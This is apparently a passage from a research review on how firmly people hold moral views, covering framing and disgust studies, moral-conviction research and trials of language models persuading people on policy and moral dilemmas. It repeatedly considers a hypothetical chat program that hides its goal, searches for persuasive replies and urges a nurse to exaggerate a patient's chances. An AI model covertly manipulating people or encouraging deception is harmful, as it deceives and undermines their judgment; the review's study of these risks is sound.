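One reported influence on moral judgment, incidental disgust, did not hold up. A series of experiments had suggested that disgust unrelated to the case, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room, makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) pooled the evidence and found only a small average effect, which disappeared after allowing for unpublished results. For *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi and colleagues, 2020), several laboratories repeated an experiment in which a bitter drink had apparently made people's judgments harsher, and they did not find the effect.

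Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an experiment in which the smell of disinfectant shifted philosophers' judgments in one direction and other people's in the opposite direction. The result may be noise. Even if the effect is real, an attacker could make little use of it without already knowing which way the target's judgment would shift.

The evidence for wording effects is much stronger than the evidence for the disgust effect. Researchers have repeated the disease problem many times, and the effect appeared in a single experiment with more than 1,300 academics. The average effect is still above zero after correction for missing studies. That correction is only an estimate, but the same kind of correction eliminated the disgust effect.

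The disgust experiments tested feelings unrelated to the case being judged, such as disgust at a bad smell, so their failure is no reason to think that emotion has little influence on moral judgment. The message that persuaded Nora mentioned the second patient's two small children, and her feelings about them concern the case itself.

### Adding small shifts together

To argue someone into almost any position, an adversary would have to combine many small influences, as the attack on the linear classifier does with thousands of pixels. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility. If each framing has a 20% chance of deciding a verdict, and the chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* framings would decide it is

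1 − 0.8^*n*

which comes to 67% for five framings and 89% for ten. But perhaps the same 20% of people are susceptible every time, and everyone else is immune. Then ten framings would do no more than one. Demaree-Cotton knew of no experiment that had tested how several framings interact, and McDonald and her colleagues were still calling for research on whether the effects add up in 2021.

When people saw a second problem with the opposite wording, their choices moved towards an even split, which suggests that an earlier framing can weaken a later one. An adversary would avoid this by making all the framings point the same way, but no one seems to have tested whether a tenth framing would still have any effect.

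Whether a manipulation reverses a judgment also depends on where the judgment started. The programmes in the disease problem save the same number of people on average, so a small effect of wording can change which one people choose. The Switch rating crossed the neutral point because it began close to it, while the Push rating began well on the bad side and stayed there in both orders. These experiments give no evidence that a change of wording would make people choose a programme that saves nobody.

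An experiment on combined effects would therefore need to use several framings that push in the same direction and test them on a view that people hold firmly. Demaree-Cotton expects such views to resist framing, because a review of framing outside morality found that the effects shrink or vanish when attitudes are strong, as with abortion. The philosophers who said their opinions were stable but shifted anyway are a reason for caution about this prediction, though someone can have a stable opinion about a runaway boxcar without caring much about it.

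## Studies of moral conviction and resistance to persuasion

Hardly anyone ever has to decide whether to divert a runaway boxcar, so it isn't very surprising that wording and order can change people's answers. People may be much harder to move on torture or abortion, where many feel that their position rests on fundamental right and wrong. Psychologists call this feeling moral conviction, and research on it is the main evidence that people would resist a skilled persuader. In most of these studies, attitudes that people saw as moral lasted longer and were harder to change. But the differences were modest, and the persuaders were much weaker than the program that talked to Nora.

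### What makes an attitude strong

Psychologists define attitude strength partly as resistance to attack, so it is trivially true that strong attitudes resist persuasion. It is more useful to ask which features, measured in advance, predict resistance. Candidates include importance (how much the person cares about the issue), certainty (how sure they are that their view is right) and extremity (how far their answer lies from the middle of the scale). Researchers usually measure importance and certainty by asking, but they can calculate extremity from the answer the person has already given.

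These features often go together, but not always. A juror, for example, can think a verdict extremely important while still being unsure of it. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note that the features separately affect how durable an attitude is and don't reliably reduce to a single underlying factor.

### Asking people what is moral

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measures moral conviction by asking people about it. They typically rate, from 1 to 5, how far their feelings about an issue reflect their core moral beliefs and how far those feelings rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong. The researchers don't decide beforehand which issues are moral, because people disagree about that. When other psychologists had people sort 40 issues, including abortion and same-sex marriage, the participants didn't unanimously class any of them as moral.

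*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) contrasts moral convictions with preferences and conventions. Driving on the right is a convention, so Americans think it is wrong to drive on the left in the United States but don't mind that the British do it. Someone with a moral conviction against torture thinks it is wrong everywhere, whatever the local law. Across 21 issues, the strength of people's moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with how objectively true they thought their position was, and at 0.44 with how universally they thought it applied.

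Skitka and her co-authors argue that moral conviction is more than caring a lot about an issue or being sure of one's view. *Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) gives the example of someone who is disgusted by the idea of eating insects and thinks it very important never to do so, but doesn't think eating them is immoral. Moral conviction also predicts behaviour that other measures of attitude strength don't fully explain. For instance, people sit further away from someone who disagrees with them on an issue they see as moral.

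By contrast, *Reconsidering Moral Issues in Politics* (2014) treats moral conviction as one dimension of attitude strength. Conviction does overlap heavily with other dimensions. Among the students in the torture study, it correlated at 0.53 with importance and 0.47 with certainty. But importance and certainty correlated at 0.48 with each other, so conviction was about as distinct from them as they were from one another. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound, since conviction can be a separate feature and still be one of several that make an attitude strong.

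### Group pressure over torture

Aramovich and his colleagues tested 163 students who had said in an earlier survey that they opposed harsh interrogation techniques such as waterboarding. Each student sat at a computer and expected to discuss the issue with four other students, whom the researchers had invented. Their opinions appeared on the screen about ten seconds apart, and the real student always answered last. In one version, all four supported torture, and in the other, one slightly opposed it. After answering, the real students clicked a button that seemed to disconnect them from the group and gave their opinion again in private.

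On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the average answer went from −2.28 in the survey to −0.20 in front of the group and −0.23 in private. In front of the group, 80% of the students expressed less opposition than before, although nobody had given them any arguments.

Moral conviction helped, but not much. The researchers held constant the students' original position, certainty, importance, religious conviction and whether they had an ally in the group. Each extra point of moral conviction on the five-point scale then went with an answer 0.32 points closer to opposing torture. The average student scored 3.71 for conviction and moved 2.08 points towards torture. For a student with the highest possible conviction who was average in every other way, the expected movement is

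2.08 − 0.32 × (5 − 3.71) ≈ 1.67

or about four-fifths of the average. Conviction explained only 2% of the variation in students' answers beyond what the other measures explained. The lone ally made a much bigger difference. One invented student who slightly opposed torture reduced the movement by about 0.86 points, as much as 2.7 extra points of conviction.

The shift probably overstates how much the group persuaded anyone. The researchers had chosen students who opposed torture in the survey, and some of those answers would have drifted back towards the middle without any pressure. Every student faced a majority in favour of torture, so we can't tell how large this drift was. The students also gave their private answers moments after their public ones, while they still expected to meet the group, and may have wanted to be consistent. Still, a drop of two points on a seven-point scale suggests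 that moral opposition to torture can be weakened.

Aramovich and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which students with strong convictions heard that most of their university disagreed with them. The students then said they were more willing to speak out, but they didn't speak out more.

### Rulings from an authority

In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the states' power to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. In a 2009 study of how people reacted, Skitka, Bauman and Lytle found that moral conviction about assisted suicide was the strongest predictor of whether people thought the ruling was fair and accepted it. People's earlier views of the Court's legitimacy mattered less. Opponents with strong convictions thought the ruling was unfair and didn't feel bound by it, even if they had respected the Court. A later study found the same pattern after the Court struck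 down laws against same-sex marriage.

The study is good evidence that people with moral convictions don't simply defer to an authority. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because it measured whether people accepted a ruling, not whether they changed their minds about assisted suicide, and someone can obey a court while still thinking it is wrong. The ruling was also about who may decide, so it gave opponents little reason to think assisted suicide was morally acceptable.

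### Telling people that their attitude is moral

The students with strong convictions about torture may also have known more about it, or had friends who shared their view, and either could explain why they gave way less. To rule out such differences, researchers have to assign conviction at random. *Making It Moral* (2016) describes three experiments in which Andrew Luttrell and three colleagues tried to do this by telling people that their attitudes were moral.

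In one study, 73 students wrote down their thoughts about recycling, which they all supported. The researchers then showed them what looked like a computer's analysis of the text. Half the students, chosen at random, read that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs, and the other half read that they reflected practical concerns. The label made no difference to how much they supported recycling. But after everyone had read an essay against recycling, the students with the moral label had changed their minds less than the others.

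The essay might have worked better on the students with the practical label only because it made practical points. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 adults and an essay that also raised moral concerns, and the moral label still made people harder to persuade. In the remaining experiment, students read about a made-up plan for a compulsory final exam. Their opinion of the plan predicted their willingness to sign a petition for it better when they had received the moral label than when they had read that their thoughts reflected equality or tradition. Sonia Chopra, a trial consultant who replied to Luttrell's article, objects that equality and tradition may be moral values too.

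The recycling experiments had a more serious gap. Everyone received one label or the other, so the moral label may have strengthened people's attitudes, or the practical label may have weakened them. The experiments were also small. With 73 people in two equal groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, and with 100 people, about 0.56. Studies that can reliably detect only large effects tend to exaggerate the ones they find. Experiments on recycling and exam rules also can't support the claim by Richard Petty, one of Luttrell's colleagues, that a moral label can instantly strengthen nearly any belief (Ohio State University, *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality*, 2016).

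If the effect is real, though, resistance isn't a reliable sign that someone holds a view deeply, since a line of made-up feedback can make people more resistant. The exam plan was fictitious, so the students' opinions of it were minutes old when they received the label. A persuader who had just won Nora over might tell her that her new view expressed her deepest principles, which could help her keep it when her colleagues objected the next morning. The recycling experiments didn't test this, because they labelled views that people already held.

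### Attitudes that nobody attacks

Luttrell and Togans found that attitudes people see as moral also last longer when no researcher is trying to change them. In five studies, 1,395 people reported their attitudes to one or more of 19 topics, including alcohol, football, gun control and same-sex marriage, and reported them again between a few days and two months later. Two people whose first answers were 10 points apart on a 100-point scale would typically still be 8.5 points apart the second time if both saw their attitude as much more moral than average (by one standard deviation). If both saw it as much less moral than average, less of the original difference would remain, typically 7.3 points.

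How the individual saw the topic mattered, but whether people in general considered it a moral one made no clear difference. The effect varied a lot between topics and was reversed for coffee and recycling. Importance was a surprisingly poor guide to stability. In two of the studies, attitudes that people called important were less stable than others once the researchers controlled for the other features.

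Such controls are less reliable than they look. Suppose only certainty makes attitudes last, and researchers measure it roughly, with a single question. People with moral convictions also tend to be certain, so their answers about conviction will contain some information about certainty that the single question missed. The analysis will then wrongly attribute some of certainty's effect to conviction. The results partly fit this explanation. In one study that measured certainty with seven questions and conviction with one, the effect of conviction was no longer statistically significant after the controls. The effect was clearest in a study with four questions on conviction and one on certainty. This might be a coincidence, since the studies also differed in topic and size.

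### How people resist

People can resist persuasion in several ways, and a persuader could get round some of them more easily than others. One is counterarguing, which means looking for flaws in the message and for reasons on the other side. Luttrell and two colleagues found some evidence of it in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019). They measured how the effect of different messages depended on the moral basis of people's attitudes, and an exploratory analysis suggested that this influence worked through people's favourable and unfavourable thoughts about the message.

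Conviction gives people a motive to counterargue, but not the ability. Nora may be determined to defend the ventilator rule and still have no answer to the point that leaving the machine where it is would also be a choice. Unlike an essay, a chat program can answer each objection she does think of, and it can prepare for the likely ones if it has a good model of her.

People can also discount the source. Aramovich and colleagues expected students with strong convictions to do this. They reasoned that people usually conform because they want acceptance or think others may know better. Someone who thinks torture is evil has little wish for acceptance from its supporters and doesn't expect to learn from them. But discounting works only if people know where the source stands. The operator's program doesn't have to disclose its goal to Nora, and it could begin by agreeing with her.

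The simplest defence against an argument is to avoid hearing it. According to Skitka and her co-authors, people who tend to moralise political issues sit further away from opponents and report more avoidance on social media. A debate judge can't use this defence, because the judge has to listen to both sides. Avoidance may also leave people with little practice in defending what they believe.

### Preparation by weakened attacks

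The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s, starting from the idea that people are bad at defending beliefs they have never had to defend. He thought that exposure to a weakened argument could prepare people to resist stronger ones, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to build up the body's defences. He tested this on truisms that people had accepted all their lives and never heard disputed, such as the benefits of brushing one's teeth after every meal. These beliefs were easy to shake. People defended them better if they had first read some weak objections together with refutations than if they had read only reasons in favour. The protection also extended to objections they hadn't seen before. On McGuire's account, the weak attack makes people realise that the belief is open to challenge, and the refutation shows them how to defend it.

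Many basic moral views resemble these truisms. Few people alive today have ever had to explain to a capable opponent why slavery is wrong. They hold that view very firmly in everyday life, but it has never been tested much. If challenged, they might resist persuasion well because they care far more about slavery than about toothbrushing, or badly because they have no arguments ready.

More recently, psychologists have used short games and videos to teach people the tricks used in misleading news, such as false experts and emotional language. This is easier than preparing people for bad moral arguments, because the trainers can usually check which news stories are misleading. Anyone who wants to inoculate Nora must first decide which arguments are bad, just as adversarial training needs correct labels. A manipulator could also use the method. If he showed her weak versions of her colleagues'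 best objections and refuted them, she might dismiss the real objections when she heard them.

### Moral arguments against moral attitudes

Moral conviction seems to protect people better against some kinds of argument than others. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, people read either moral or practical arguments about legalising marijuana or about recycling. The more they saw their attitude as moral, the less the practical arguments moved them, but they showed no such extra resistance to moral arguments. Luttrell adds that for people whose opinion on marijuana had no moral basis, the moral arguments were no better than the practical ones and sometimes worse. The most effective argument therefore depended on the reader, and a surrogate model could learn to predict which argument would work on whom.

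Other findings don't fit this pattern neatly. The moral label in the second recycling experiment protected people from an essay that included moral points. Luttrell and Togans also cite a 2019 study by Brannon and Gawronski that found no relationship between moralisation and resistance on several topics. Conviction may offer no general protection, or small differences between messages may matter a great deal.

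*Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022) reports two survey experiments in which a large majority of American adults rejected the practical argument that torture doesn't work. A researcher who tested only that argument might have concluded that supporters of torture can't be persuaded, even though a different argument might have persuaded them.

Political psychologists have also studied moral reframing, in which a persuader defends a position by appealing to values that its opponents hold. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* (2017) builds on evidence that American conservatives put more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and sanctity. A campaigner for clean rivers might therefore talk to conservatives about keeping the land pure rather than about harm to wildlife. Reframing lets people keep a moral conviction while offering them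 a different conclusion to draw from it.

None of these studies searched for the most effective message. The torture experiment used a few ratings on a screen, and the recycling experiments used one essay each. They show that some attitudes change less than others under the same mild pressure. A stronger message could alter which attitudes change least, particularly if it appeals to the conviction itself.

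### Raising and lowering conviction

People's sense that an issue is moral can change. Skitka and her co-authors point out that over the last 50 or 60 years, many people came to see smoking as a moral matter rather than a matter of taste. The first legal restrictions on abortion in the United States came less from moral concern than from worries about medical licensing and doctors' desire to keep out competitors such as midwives.

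People can also start to treat political positions as moral ones within a single election campaign. Dolan (2024), in *New research unravels the troubling link between polarization and attitude moralization*, reports on a study of the 2020 US presidential election that linked this tendency to how polarised people thought politics was. A study like this can't easily show which came first, since people who moralise politics may also see more polarisation.

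Skitka and colleagues describe two ways in which an attitude might become moral. In a moral shock, something such as a disturbing photograph provokes strong emotions and thoughts that mark the issue as moral. In moral piggybacking, someone connects the issue to a moral belief they already have, as when a person who thinks killing is wrong begins to apply this to eating meat. The evidence that emotion plays a role is consistent, but the evidence for piggybacking is mixed. In *Attitude moralization*, Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt reviewed two experiments and a field study and concluded that moralisation probably doesn't stem from perceptions of harm. Attempts to moralise an issue can backfire if people feel manipulated, or if they enjoy what the persuader condemns.

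In experiments that Kodapanakkal and colleagues published in 2022, moral arguments strengthened the moral conviction behind people's attitudes, while nonmoral arguments weakened it. Luttrell's practical label may also have weakened conviction. The program could therefore attack in two stages. It could spend a week discussing the ventilator rule with Nora as a question of bed numbers and staffing, and argue for a change only once the rule had begun to feel like an administrative matter. An experiment that measures her conviction once and then shows her a single message would not detect this.

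### Firm views can be wrong

Someone whom no argument could persuade might still be wrong. People on both sides of the abortion debate hold their views with strong conviction and experience them as facts about the world. If there is a fact of the matter, many of them are wrong, and their conviction doesn't help us tell which ones. If Nora's view of the ventilator rule is a moral conviction, it may help her resist the program's arguments, but it may also make her just as resistant to a colleague who makes the same case fairly.

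Conviction can also make people care less about how an outcome is reached. In a study that Skitka and colleagues describe, some people read that a criminal defendant had been executed after a fair trial, and others read that vigilantes had killed him before his trial. People who were convinced that he was guilty thought his death equally fair in both cases, and people who were convinced that he was innocent thought it equally unfair. Whether he had a trial affected the judgments only of people who weren't sure. In other studies, people with strong convictions tolerated lying and even violence that served a cause they thought was right.

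A persuader could exploit this without weakening anyone's conviction. Suppose Nora feels strongly that the hospital must never take a ventilator away from a patient. The program could agree with her, warn her that the committee is about to vote the other way, and suggest that she exaggerate the patient's chances in her report. Her conviction would make this suggestion more attractive. Researchers who only checked whether people gave up their convictions would record that Nora had resisted.

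## Trials of how far language models move political attitudes

Language models are much more persuasive than the essays and on-screen ratings used in the studies of moral conviction. Researchers have tested them in randomized trials with tens of thousands of people. Typically, a model talks with each person about a political issue for about ten minutes, and the researchers measure the person's attitude just before and just after. These trials give the best available estimates of how far an AI can move people's attitudes in one conversation, at least on policy questions.

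### Size, training and conversation

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, using 707 policy statements. One statement was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers then told a model to win each participant over without revealing this goal. Participants could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the policy again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

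Some people read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than its message did, making it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more, a gain of 52%. People also spent longer on a conversation and read more text, so the back-and-forth may not explain all of its advantage. Still, experiments that show people one written argument probably understate how far a chat program could move them.

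Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points. How developers refined a model after its initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o were released about seven months apart and are probably equal in size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, although both are probably much larger.

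### A small search for persuasive replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to use earlier conversations to make models more persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations didn't help. They succeeded when they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

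The program in Nora's case did this on a much smaller scale, with the reward model as the surrogate. For two open models from Meta, the reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller of the two became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

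We can roughly estimate what a larger search would have added for the open models. On a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts is typically 1.63 standard deviations above average, against 3.85 for the best of 10,000. If the real gain grows in proportion, it becomes

2.3 × 3.85 / 1.63 ≈ 5.4 points

for a total effect of about 13 points. That assumes the reward model predicts the effects of extreme drafts as well as those of ordinary ones, which is optimistic. On the other hand, the researchers think their own search fell short of what the method could do, because it only compared drafts written under the same instructions. A search across different styles of persuasion would have had more to choose from.

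Tailoring the argument to the individual added a surprisingly small 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. The researchers gave models the person's initial rating and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. They used this information in prompts, in training and in the reward model. The small effect suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments in similar ways, which would leave an adversary little to gain from looking for each person's weak spot. But the models had only a short profile of each person. They had no record of how that person had responded to hundreds of earlier arguments, which is the kind of data that would reveal an unusual weakness.

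### More facts and less accuracy

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. When they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, 27% more. Moral reframing, which appeals to the person's own values, persuaded less than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the person's views and listening sympathetically. Both might work better when a human uses them.

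Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model also slightly increased the share of false claims from the open models.

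The falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence wherever that would help, it did not become more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across the whole study, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

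The researchers estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information. They picked the most persuasive combinations in one part of the data and measured their effect in another, so that a lucky result wouldn't inflate the estimate. The effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Conversations using these combinations contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

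The program in Nora's case used no false claims, so its closest equivalent would be a persuader restricted to true ones. The results suggest that such a persuader would be somewhat less effective, mainly because it would have fewer claims to make, but nobody has measured how much less.

Instructions to use facts don't help every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same instructions with newer models and 19,145 people. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took its side by 17 percentage points under plain instructions, but by only 13 points when told to use facts. The other three models did about as well or slightly better when told to use facts. An adversary would therefore have to retest its methods on each new model.

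### AI against human experts

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a real campaign advertisement. A conversation with a model added 20 percentage points to support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, while the advertisement added 13.5. But the advertisement lasted no more than a minute and couldn't answer questions, so comparing the models with a human opponent in the same chat window is a fairer test.

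Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran that test in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers didn't tell these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Three of the experiments used ten British policy statements, and a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people compared with that control group.

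| Persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations over a career, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Selected over four rounds from 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, with 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
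| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours spent learning from the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | | Instructions to use facts | about 13 |

The human experts had an incentive to try hard, since the best performer in each expert group won £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also voted on which policies everyone would argue for. AI still beat these elite debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

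The tournament selected for good persuaders rather than good messages. Its best performers moved people only 2.5 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and some of that difference may have come from practice and better pay. Finding more talented human persuaders therefore seems to add little persuasion on these issues.

AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. This is compatible with an average shift of 13 points, because a fairly small change, such as from 40 to 53, can turn an opponent into a supporter. A few people just below the midpoint would probably have crossed it anyway when they answered again. That should affect the human persuaders' figures too, so AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points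 is more informative than the 48%.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by changing the conditions for both the AI and the debaters.

The researchers first helped the human debaters. The 43 who returned for the second experiment could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have said there. After this, they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

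The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as a debater's and made it wait about as long before replying. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of under two points either way. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell only about half as much.

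So the AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were also very bad at telling when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot.

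It isn't clear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little support. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, in which case a persuader could win with padding. Or a long list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. The AI would then be searching for what sways that person during the conversation, without a profile of them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of volume from that of speed, since fast, long replies leave people less chance to think of objections.

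According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford thinks these results are good news about how reasonable people are, because the AI persuades them with facts rather than some sinister magic. He has a point, since it would be much more worrying if flattery had worked best. But people responded about as strongly to false claims as to true ones. They may be reasonable to change their minds when given evidence and still be easy to mislead, because they can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

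A debate judge would be in a similar position, except that an opponent could point out the false claims. Rules that gave both sides equal space would also help, because otherwise a debater might win by making claims faster than its opponent could answer them.

### Donations and petitions

People give up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey, so the last of the four experiments measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers or an AI talked to people who had each earned a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI's larger effect is striking because the canvassers were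 professionals doing their usual work, but few people object to helping children, and such a small donation doesn't require anyone to give up a principle.

A larger study suggests that changing people's opinions is quite different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, the treatment of mother pigs, and asylum seekers' right to work. To sign, participants had to give their real name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

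The models raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Yet the versions that most increased support for a petition did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

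These correlations are across ways of persuading, not across people, so they don't show that people signed petitions they disagreed with. They are also imprecise, because so few ways of persuading were compared. A standard 95% confidence interval would include correlations as high as about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second, so we can't conclude that the two effects are unrelated.

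The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes in the second experiment, but the worst for getting signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7. The models also changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did.

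So a persuader can often get people to act by using the values they already have. If the operator of Nora's chat program wanted a particular vote from the committee, it might do better to persuade a sympathetic colleague to attend than to try to change Nora's principles. An experiment that measured only attitudes would not detect this kind of influence.

### From policies to values

Most of these trials concern policies, and a person can change their mind about a policy without changing their values. Suppose someone opposes the net-zero target because she thinks it will make poor households poorer. A model tells her, truthfully or not, that the target would lower their bills. She moves 20 points towards supporting it, but cares about poor households as much as before. The success of fact-heavy arguments fits the reply Wei Dai received in 2018, that persuasion would more likely work by changing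 beliefs about facts.

Many of the policies also had little moral content for most people. The topics in the 2025 trials included mortgage rates and public-sector pay, and the rating scales didn't ask whether anything was right or wrong. Some other trials have used more heated issues. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that an AI reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points in an American trial. This suggests that models can also change opinions on divisive subjects, but it doesn't show how well they would do against a conviction that torture is always wrong. Separate trials have had chatbots discuss moral dilemmas directly.

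The positions were also fairly ordinary. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the first ten policies in the 2025 trials for their moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move in either direction. That is sensible for comparing models, but it selects issues on which many people can already see both sides. No one tried to persuade people of extreme positions, such as abolishing elections or bringing back slavery. We can therefore infer very little from an average shift of 10 to 16 points on an ordinary policy about how many people a model could persuade to accept an extreme one.

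The trials may in some ways overstate what a persuader could do in ordinary life. The researchers paid participants, and most people might not spend ten minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot for free. Such reluctance would limit mass persuasion more than attacks on a debate judge, whose job is to keep reading. The figures also measure attitudes immediately after the conversation. Researchers later recontacted some participants to see how much of the change had lasted.

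In other ways, the trials exposed participants to weaker persuasion than they could face elsewhere. The strongest search chose among 12 to 20 replies at a time, using a reward model that had learned what tends to persuade people in general. In most cases, a model had only one short conversation with a person about each issue, so it couldn't try an argument, see which part worked and come back later with a better one. The operator of Nora's chat program could let it do that every evening for a year.

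## Trials of language models on moral judgments

In most of the political trials, a model could persuade people by telling them something new about a policy, without changing their values. A moral dilemma leaves less room for this because its facts are given. In a few trials, people have discussed such dilemmas with a language model or read its advice about them, and many changed their verdicts. In two trials, some changes lasted at least two weeks, but in one of them the ratings might have changed the same way without a chatbot.

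### Advice about a runaway trolley

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They report in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023) that it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. A week later, they showed each of 1,851 Americans one of its answers, in some cases attributing it to a "moral advisor". Each person then judged either the Switch case or a version of the Push case with a large stranger on a bridge in place of the hiker.

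The advice shifted verdicts on both cases. The same researchers give the figures for Push in a later paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). When ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger, 63% of people thought pushing was right, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. When the advice seemed to come from a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. This is a large effect on a verdict that had seemed firm. The average rating of Push had hardly changed when Schwitzgebel and Cushman reordered their cases.

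As with the two wordings of the disease problem, ChatGPT's 38-point gap means that at least 38% of people would have given a different verdict if they had seen the other recommendation. Each of these people would have been swayed by one of the two recommendations, so at least 19% of the verdicts were ones people wouldn't have given on their own.

Across the whole experiment, 80% of people said they would have made the same judgment without advice. That alone doesn't show that they underestimated the advice's influence, because it may have changed only about one verdict in five. Better evidence is that the judgments people said they would have made on their own varied with the advice they had read. If they had known how the advice affected them, those answers would have been about the same in every group.

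The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the answers of the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who followed the advice may have remembered it better, in which case excluding those who couldn't recall these details would exaggerate the effect. The study also had no group without advice, so we can't tell which of the two recommendations influenced people more.

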